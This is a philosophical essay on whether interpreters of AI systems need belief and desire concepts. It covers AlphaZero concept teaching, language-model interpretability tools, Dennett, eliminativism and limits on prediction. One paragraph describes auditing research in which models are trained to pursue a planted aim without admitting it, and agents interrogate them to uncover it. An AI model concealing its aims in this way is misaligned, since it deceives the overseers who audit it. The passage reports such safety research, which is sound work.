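DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked and to teach them to grandmasters.

Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and settles on the one it rates best. The researchers compared its activations along the chosen line, z⁺, with its activations along lines it had rejected, z⁻. They then looked for the simplest list of numbers v such that

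v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Each v was a candidate concept, a possible reason for preferring one line to another.

Few candidate concepts passed the researchers' two tests. First, they tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet play that way, by training it on positions that illustrated the concept. This ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped any concept that activations from human games could express as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. At those rates, 17 or 18 of every thousand candidates would pass both tests.

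Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then solved puzzles built on the surviving concepts. Afterwards they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new ones that used the same concepts. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
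| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small, the later puzzles may have been easier, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's solutions. Answers were also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued that we need new words for machines' concepts, but the grandmasters in this study learned from examples alone, without new words. The concepts resemble the invented feature *zeb*, because they concern chess positions and give us no new way to describe the player. The grandmasters still talked about AlphaZero in the usual way. One wrote that White "is not in a hurry" and that AlphaZero "is acting on these premises". The researchers had made a similar assumption when they defined a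 plan as a deliberate sequence of actions with an underlying reason.

Schut and colleagues suggest that, because AlphaZero learned by playing itself, it assumes that its opponent plays perfectly and has the same knowledge it does. A human in a drawn position may complicate the game, hoping that a tired opponent will make a mistake. Dennett's interpreter would lower its estimate of such an opponent's rationality, but AlphaZero never does. A machine can therefore be superhuman at chess and still be poor at predicting human players.

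### Interpreters made from language models

Language models now do much of the interpreting of other models, and we can check whether their explanations mention beliefs. The simplest tools explain one part of a network at a time. Such a tool receives passages of text, with a record of how strongly a feature of the network responded to each word, and writes a short description such as "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers can score the description by testing how well another model can use it to predict the feature's responses to new passages. Most of these descriptions name a topic and don't need to attribute beliefs to the network.

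Other tools take a network's activations and answer questions about them in English. Their makers can score the answers when they already know the truth, for instance because they wrote the prompt that produced the activations. These tools tend to use belief and desire terms whenever the questions do. If someone asks what a model believes about its user, the tool will probably name a belief, and it might well do so even if the network had none.

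Auditing agents, which Anthropic described in 2025, are language models that look for hidden aims in other models. To test one, researchers train a model to pursue some aim without admitting it. The agent then questions the model, sometimes with tools for examining its activations, and writes a report. The audit succeeds if the agent identifies the planted aim in its report. This is a fair test of whether the agent can find a hidden aim, but it doesn't show that the agent would have thought of aims without being told to look for them.

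Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built Mechanist, a team of AI agents that takes a topic from a person, proposes hypotheses about how AI models work, runs experiments on the models and reports its conclusions. It can draw on a library of 13,000 studies of AI models and a database of 43 million scientific papers. To test how well it runs experiments, the researchers gave it the main claims of 16 recent papers, but not the papers, and had it devise its own checks. Three human experts scored it between 83% and 92% on four aspects of its work, such as experimental design, and ranked it ahead of Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose agent. These scores measure how carefully it works, not whether its explanations use the best concepts.

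Mechanist does use belief terms, and one of its products is a "mechanism theory of belief". For example, a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. A model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is, and "Los Angeles" when asked where James thinks it is, but models often get one of these wrong. In the small model Pythia-1B, Mechanist identified the attention heads responsible, which are components that pass information between tokens. Switching off one head cut the model's accuracy on beliefs like James's from 86% to 34%, but left its accuracy on the facts at 71%. Switching off three other heads cut its accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21%, and raised its accuracy on the beliefs to 100%.

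An engineer could describe the same result without mentioning belief. Perhaps one head copies the answer from the prompt, and the other three retrieve the answer the model memorised in training. With those three switched off, the model would keep repeating the prompt, which is correct whenever the question is about James. Wang and colleagues say they use "belief" only operationally, to mean a model's internal representation or expressed acceptance of a proposition as true. Mechanist could have taken the word from the studies it was able to consult, and the paper explains the two kinds of error by comparing them with errors psychologists have found in people.

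Mechanist's reports also use desire terms. In one experiment, Mechanist trained a model to prefer bananas when drawing fruit, then trained a second model on the first one's other pictures, none of which contained bananas. When asked to draw its favourite fruit, the second model drew a banana 26% of the time, against 2% for a model trained on pictures from an ordinary teacher. The paper calls this a preference, though it could equally be called a change in how often the model draws bananas.

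### A test without borrowed words

Language models learned to write from human text, in which people constantly explain one another by what they believe and want. Suppose a language model used as an interpreter would say "the model thinks" 95% of the time when a superhuman interpreter would also find this the best description, and 90% of the time when it would not. Hearing "the model thinks" should then raise someone's confidence that the superhuman interpreter would agree from 50% to only 51%.

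The vocabulary also gets in through the task, as when researchers tell an auditing agent to look for hidden aims, and through the scoring, because judges are likely to favour explanations in terms they already know. In the tests of Mechanist's hypotheses, the judge was another language model. Deleting "believe" and "want" from the training text would not help much, because a story in which a man searches the drawer where his keys used to be teaches the idea without the words.

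A better test would use an interpreter that had never learned from human text. It would learn to predict AI systems by watching them, with a limit on how much it could store about each one, because with unlimited storage it would have no need for short descriptions. The researchers would also have to hide the systems' own words, or an interpreter that learned to predict a language model's sentences would pick up "believe" from them. In the kidney experiment, for example, they could show the interpreter each patient's profile as unlabeled numbers and the model's sixteen answers as arbitrary symbols.

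They would then examine what the interpreter had stored. If it had found something like belief, one stored quantity should predict many different kinds of answer, as z did. But that quantity might still describe the patient's health rather than the model's view of it. To check, the researchers could give the model a false laboratory result and give the interpreter the true one, just as ToMnet had access to swaps that its agents missed. If the quantity followed the false result, it would be tracking the model's view.

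Beliefs also combine freely with desires. Suppose one model has read the false result, and another has instructions to avoid unnecessary tests. The researchers could combine the interpreter's record of the first model's information with its record of the second model's goal, and check whether the combination predicts what a misinformed model with that goal would do. They would also need to show the interpreter some systems that there is no reason to describe as having beliefs, such as a triangle that only moves in circles. If the interpreter stored similar quantities for the triangle, those quantities would probably come from how the interpreter was built.

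If an interpreter predicted language models well without storing anything like beliefs, Churchland's supporters would have much better evidence than they have now. If it did store something like beliefs, the pattern may have come from the people whose writing the models learned from, as a critic might reply, but by Dennett's test a pattern's history does not affect whether it is real.

None of the teams described here has run the whole test. ToMnet comes closest, because it learned from movements alone, kept separate records of what agents could see and what they wanted, and handled agents with false beliefs. But its designers had given it one component for an agent's character and another for its current mental state. They had also given the agents goals and trained them to estimate where the objects were, so the agents already had something like beliefs and desires for ToMnet to find. They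 did not try combining one agent's record with another's, and they did not test ToMnet on language models, whose goals and beliefs, if they have any, nobody deliberately designed.

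## Whether interpreters must treat themselves and each other as believers

ToMnet predicted its agents' behavior from observation alone, without questioning them or influencing them with its predictions. Nozick's Martians are equally detached from us. Dennett thought that no intelligent being could be this detached from everyone. Even a Martian who saw humans as swarms of particles would have to treat somebody as a believer, if only itself, and so would already have the concept of belief.

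### From a wager to a concept

The argument grew out of the flaw that Dennett admitted in his prediction contest. Even if the Earthling passes for a Martian, the Martian who bets against him is treating an opponent as a believer. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Martians who avoid wagers and conversations with us may fail to recognise us as believers.
2. They still observe, theorise, predict and communicate among themselves.
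3. Beings that do these things view themselves as intentional systems.
4. So the Martians have the concepts of belief and desire, whether or not they apply them to us.
5. Where there are intelligent beings, the patterns that those concepts describe must be there too, whether or not anyone cares to see them.

Dennett allowed that a being can take the physical stance toward itself. A Martian, for example, could work out which of its own nerve cells would fire next. But he thought it could not give up the intentional stance toward itself altogether.

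In a footnote, Dennett wondered whether some intelligent beings might have no use for communicating, predicting or observing. He wrote that there might be "marvelous, nifty, invulnerable entities" like that, but he could not see what would lead us to call them intelligent. These entities would not help Nozick, whose Martians are superb predictors. But the footnote shows that Dennett's argument relies partly on what we are willing to call intelligent.

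Dennett's argument relies mainly on the claim that beings that theorise and predict must view themselves as intentional systems, but he gave no separate argument for it. Whether it is true depends on what theorising and predicting involve. A weather program predicts without any view of itself, and it can even correct its own errors. If its forecasts for one airport have been two degrees too warm, it can subtract two degrees, as we might allow for a clock that runs fast. A human theorist also notices that two of her opinions conflict, asks which she has the better reason to hold, and works out what else she must give up. It is hard to describe this without saying that she takes some things to be true and knows she may be wrong. Dennett's claim is plausible but nearly true by definition if theorising means all of that, and false if it only means turning data into accurate forecasts.

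A superhuman AI interpreter might or might not need to treat itself as a believer. One that only calculated forecasts would need no more self-understanding than a weather program. One that spent weeks on an investigation would have to keep track of which of its conclusions rested on a document that later proved to be forged. It might do so with a list of statements, each with a probability and a source. Such a list distinguishes how the interpreter takes things to be from how they are, and drawing that distinction is a large part of what we use the word "belief" for.

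*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online summary of Dennett's paper for people working on AI safety, goes further than he did in this passage. It claims that even the beliefs and desires we experience as our own arise when parts of the mind apply the intentional stance to other parts, or to the whole. If that is right, whether an AI interpreter sees itself as a believer depends on whether it has a part that models the rest of it. Designers might leave such a part out, and training might not produce one.

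An interpreter that does have the concept of belief need not apply it to any particular thing, as Dennett conceded when he let the Martians overlook us. People call each other believers without saying the same of their kettles. Still, a Martian that called its fellows believers but refused to call us believers would need a reason. Being able to calculate our behavior is a poor one, because a cleverer Martian could calculate its behavior too. But this only shows that the Martian should judge us by the standard it applies to its fellows, and an AI system might fail to meet that standard.

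Being unable to avoid a way of thinking doesn't make it true. Two lines of equal length look unequal when one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails, even after we have measured them. Perhaps seeing ourselves and each other as believers is a similar illusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, mental fictionalists regard talk of beliefs as make-believe. On their view, we speak as if people had beliefs, much as children act as if a doll were crying, and this helps us pick out patterns in what people do. One difficulty is that pretending seems to require thoughts. The fictionalist Adam Toon answers that pretence is a social practice governed by norms, which we can describe without mentioning thoughts.

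Dennett can explain better than most why Martians must count themselves as believers, because on his account a thing has beliefs if treating it as a believer works. A Martian that decides on Monday to take a measurement on Friday treats itself as a believer, since it expects that on Friday it will still want the result and remember why. If such expectations usually failed, it would rarely finish an experiment. Its success as a scientist is therefore evidence that it has beliefs, but not that the things it studies do.

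### Denying that there are beliefs

The Martian might insist that it has no beliefs and that its theory of itself mentions only states of its nervous system. Philosophers have argued over a human version of this reply, Churchland's view that science will discard beliefs as it discarded phlogiston. Critics including Lynne Rudder Baker argued that this view refutes itself because asserting something requires believing it, so anyone who asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one.

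Eliminativists point out that the statement "there are no beliefs" is not contradictory, and was presumably true before there was any life. Critics object to someone asserting it, because they hold that assertion requires belief. But that principle is part of the theory the eliminativist wants to replace, so the critics assume what they need to prove. Patricia Churchland compared them to someone in the seventeenth century who might have told a man who denied the existence of vital spirit that, if he were right, he would be dead and unable to claim anything.

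Paul Boghossian's more careful version concerns content, or what beliefs and sentences are about. He argued that any reason for denying that beliefs have content applies equally to sentences. The eliminativist must then hold both that no sentence is true or false and that sentences attributing content to beliefs are false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that Boghossian had attributed to his opponents a theory of meaning based on truth conditions, which many of them reject. They admitted that eliminativists would have to develop a different theory, but thought this made eliminativism implausible rather than incoherent.

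Philosophers still disagree about whether eliminativism refutes itself. William Lycan rejects the view but thinks this charge against it is hopeless. Slagle (2020), in *Yes, Eliminative Materialism Is Self‐Defeating*, maintains that anyone who argues for eliminativism, or even contemplates it, must start by using the categories it rejects. Tümkaya examined the usual accusations against the Churchlands and concluded that their theory survives most of them. Slagle's observation seems true but harmless. Chemists had to explain what was wrong with phlogiston to people who thought in terms of phlogiston, and using the word did not commit them to believing in the substance.

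So Dennett cannot show that the Martian contradicts itself when it says it has no beliefs, but he can ask what it puts in their place. The Martian has to distinguish between saying that a bridge is safe because it takes the bridge to be safe and lying about it to get rid of a rival. If its new vocabulary marks that difference and connects it with what the Martian does next, many people would say that the Martian has kept the concept of belief and changed the word.

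### An informant or a thermometer

An interpreter may need to take the intentional stance toward others as well as itself. Dennett credited the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire with the point that we must keep taking this stance toward other people if we want to learn what they know. When Mrs Gardner's daughter asks her mother what time dinner is and believes the answer, she assumes her mother knows and means to tell her. But we also learn from things that know nothing, such as a thermometer, which we rely on because the liquid inside expands with heat.

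AI systems now put questions to one another, and it isn't obvious which of these they are doing. Suppose a supermarket's ordering agent asks a supplier's agent every week whether the strawberries will arrive by Friday. It has kept a record of 200 answers:

| Answer | Times given | Strawberries on time |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 160 | 152 |
| No | 40 | 10 |

The strawberries came on time in 162 of the 200 weeks, so before asking the supplier's agent, the ordering agent puts the chance at 81%. After a "yes" it puts the chance at 95%, and after a "no" at 25%. It could make the same estimates if the supplier's agent were a box with a green light and a red one. It can therefore use the supplier's agent as an instrument, without supposing that it knows anything about lorries.

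Suppose the supplier's agent says "yes" at nine o'clock on Thursday, and at noon a flood closes the coast road. The record contains no earlier floods. The ordering agent reasons that the supplier's agent hadn't heard about the road when it answered, so it passes on the news and asks again. The supplier's agent replies that the lorry will go inland and arrive on Saturday, and that the supermarket might want a smaller order because the fruit will be a day older. Nobody asked about the size of the order, but the advice makes sense if the supplier's agent has worked out that the supermarket wants strawberries it can sell.

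Here the ordering agent treats the other system as an informant. It adjusts for what the system has and hasn't been told, makes sense of advice it didn't ask for, and gives the system a reason to change its answer, which wouldn't work on a thermometer.

An engineer could imitate much of this without mentioning belief. A traveller who sees that an airport's departure board was last refreshed at nine o'clock allows for that without thinking the board has beliefs. Similarly, the ordering agent's record could include the time of each answer and the state of the roads. But that data helps only if the record contains similar past cases, and the agent had none when the first flood came. It could handle the flood because it treated the other system as knowing about some events and not others.

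Hampshire's point therefore needs some qualification. We can learn facts from a system without treating it as a believer, as with the record of yeses and noes. We can also treat a system as a believer without relying on what it tells us. Auditing agents do this when they question a model that may have a hidden aim and use its answers as clues about the model rather than trusting them. It is hard for an interpreter to do without the intentional stance when it wants to rely on answers to new questions from a source that may be ignorant, mistaken or dishonest in ways it hasn't seen before.

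A superhuman interpreter that had the weights of the supplier's agent and everything the agent had read could run a copy or train a probe. It could then treat the agent as a sort of thermometer again rather than an informant. But it could not work out where a lorry is from extra computing power alone. It would need a sensor, a record or someone who knows. Only a Laplacean predictor, which already has the position of every lorry, would have nothing to learn from anybody.

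### Forecasts that reach their target

Even a Laplacean predictor can run into difficulty if it tells a system what it predicts the system will do. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box receives a prediction of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one. It is easy to build, obeys ordinary physics, and has no intentions.

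Let x be the forecast, with 0 for red and 1 for green, and let f(x) be what the box does on receiving it. A forecast comes true only if

x = f(x).

The box follows the rule f(x) = 1 − x, so a true forecast would need x to be one half. Neither light has that value, so no forecast given to the box can be true. As Ismael says, no amount of information, time or computing power will help the predictor as long as it must reveal its forecast to the box.

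Donald MacKay wrote about the logic of predicting one's own choices in 1960, and the philosopher Michael Scriven raised the problem for human behaviour in 1965. In one of Scriven's versions, the predictor doesn't reveal the forecast, but the target has the same information, works out what the predictor will conclude, and does the opposite. Whether this works depends partly on who calculates faster, which led to a debate about speed. Ismael's version avoids that debate because the box waits for the forecast.

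A laboratory could stage this with a language model by telling it which of two words it will write and instructing it to write the other. By running a copy twice, once with each forecast, the laboratory could find out what the model would do in either case. It would know, for example, that the model writes "green" after the forecast "red". It could keep a correct forecast hidden from the model, but it couldn't show the model one, because the model would then write the other word. The calculation therefore leaves nothing about the model unknown, unless the model can also work out the hidden forecast.

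Many forecasts can be correct even though publishing them changes the outcome. Suppose the Martians publish a forecast x of the closing Dow Jones average, and traders react so that the average closes at 500 + x/2. If the Martians announce 900, the average closes at 950, but if they announce 1,000, it closes at 1,000. They can find the right number only by allowing for the effect of publishing it. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) criticised an earlier claim that no forecast can allow for the effect of telling it to the person it concerns, and noted that engineers have well-established methods for such problems.

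Wolpert also proved a more general limit on what he calls inference devices, which are anything that someone can set up to answer a yes-or-no question, such as a scientist with a computer. A device infers a quantity if, for every such question about the quantity's value, some setting of the device guarantees the right answer. He showed that two devices cannot infer each other if any setting of one is compatible with any setting of the other.

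The proof uses Y₁ and Y₂ for the two devices' answers, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. If device 1 can infer device 2, it has a setting that guarantees Y₁ = Y₂, which answers "Will device 2 answer yes?" If device 2 can infer device 1, it has a setting that guarantees Y₂ = −Y₁, which answers "Will device 1 answer no?" If both devices use these settings at once, then Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible because Y₁ is either +1 or −1.

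Wolpert's theorem doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of the devices, and it applies even to machines that could compute things no ordinary computer can. It rules out only a guarantee that two interpreters will both predict each other perfectly, as they might want to in a negotiation. According to Plus Magazine, Wolpert has joked that there cannot be two gods who both observe everything perfectly. A superhuman interpreter might still predict an ordinary chatbot without fail, provided the chatbot could not also predict the interpreter without fail. Two superhuman interpreters could each predict the other well most of the time.

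Ismael adds a reason why no being inside the universe could be a Laplacean predictor, even if it kept its forecasts to itself. To be sure what will happen here in an hour, it would need to know what is happening everywhere within the distance light travels in an hour. That region extends past Jupiter, and light from its outer parts has not yet arrived. In practice, almost nothing near Jupiter affects share prices. Revealing forecasts also has negligible effects for some purposes, such as predicting tides, but Ismael thinks it is extremely disruptive in social life, because people act on what they think others expect of them.

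### What more computing power cannot do

These limits do not by themselves favour the intentional stance, because the design-stance description "It flashes whichever light the forecast did not name" describes the box completely. The intentional stance has an advantage when the target can learn of a forecast in many ways. Suppose a rival firm's trading agent wants to surprise a superhuman interpreter that trades against it. The agent may read the interpreter's forecast in a newspaper, hear of it from another agent, or infer it from the interpreter's purchases. "It will do the opposite of whatever it thinks I expect" covers all of these cases, as well as the case where the agent has heard a false rumour about the forecast and so does exactly what the interpreter expected.

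If the interpreter had the rival's weights, it could calculate the rival's response to any one message. But no forecast would stay true once the rival discovered it, so the interpreter has to plan for what the rival will do depending on what it learns or suspects. Describing the rival in terms of beliefs suits this planning, which would still be necessary with a faster computer. Another vocabulary might work as well, so long as it kept track of what the rival takes to be true and what it is trying to do.

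The interpreter's own choices raise a related problem. Suppose the interpreter is a trusted forecaster, and customers will empty a shaky bank if it says the bank will fail but leave their money there if it says the bank will survive. Whichever forecast it announces will come true, so it cannot calculate which one is correct without first choosing which to announce. Ismael thinks a decision is likewise a prediction that makes itself true, and that evidence about the world leaves us free to choose it according to our preferences.

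This comes close to Dennett's claim that a thinking being cannot drop the intentional stance toward itself, but for a reason unrelated to limited intelligence. An interpreter that takes part in events has to settle some questions by wanting one outcome more than another. Still, a program could settle the question about the bank by announcing whichever forecast comes first in the alphabet. We might say it had made a choice, but it would not need to think of itself as wanting anything. If it also weighed what depositors would lose and explained its announcement to the bank's regulator, it would be much harder for it to do without some idea of what it wanted and why.
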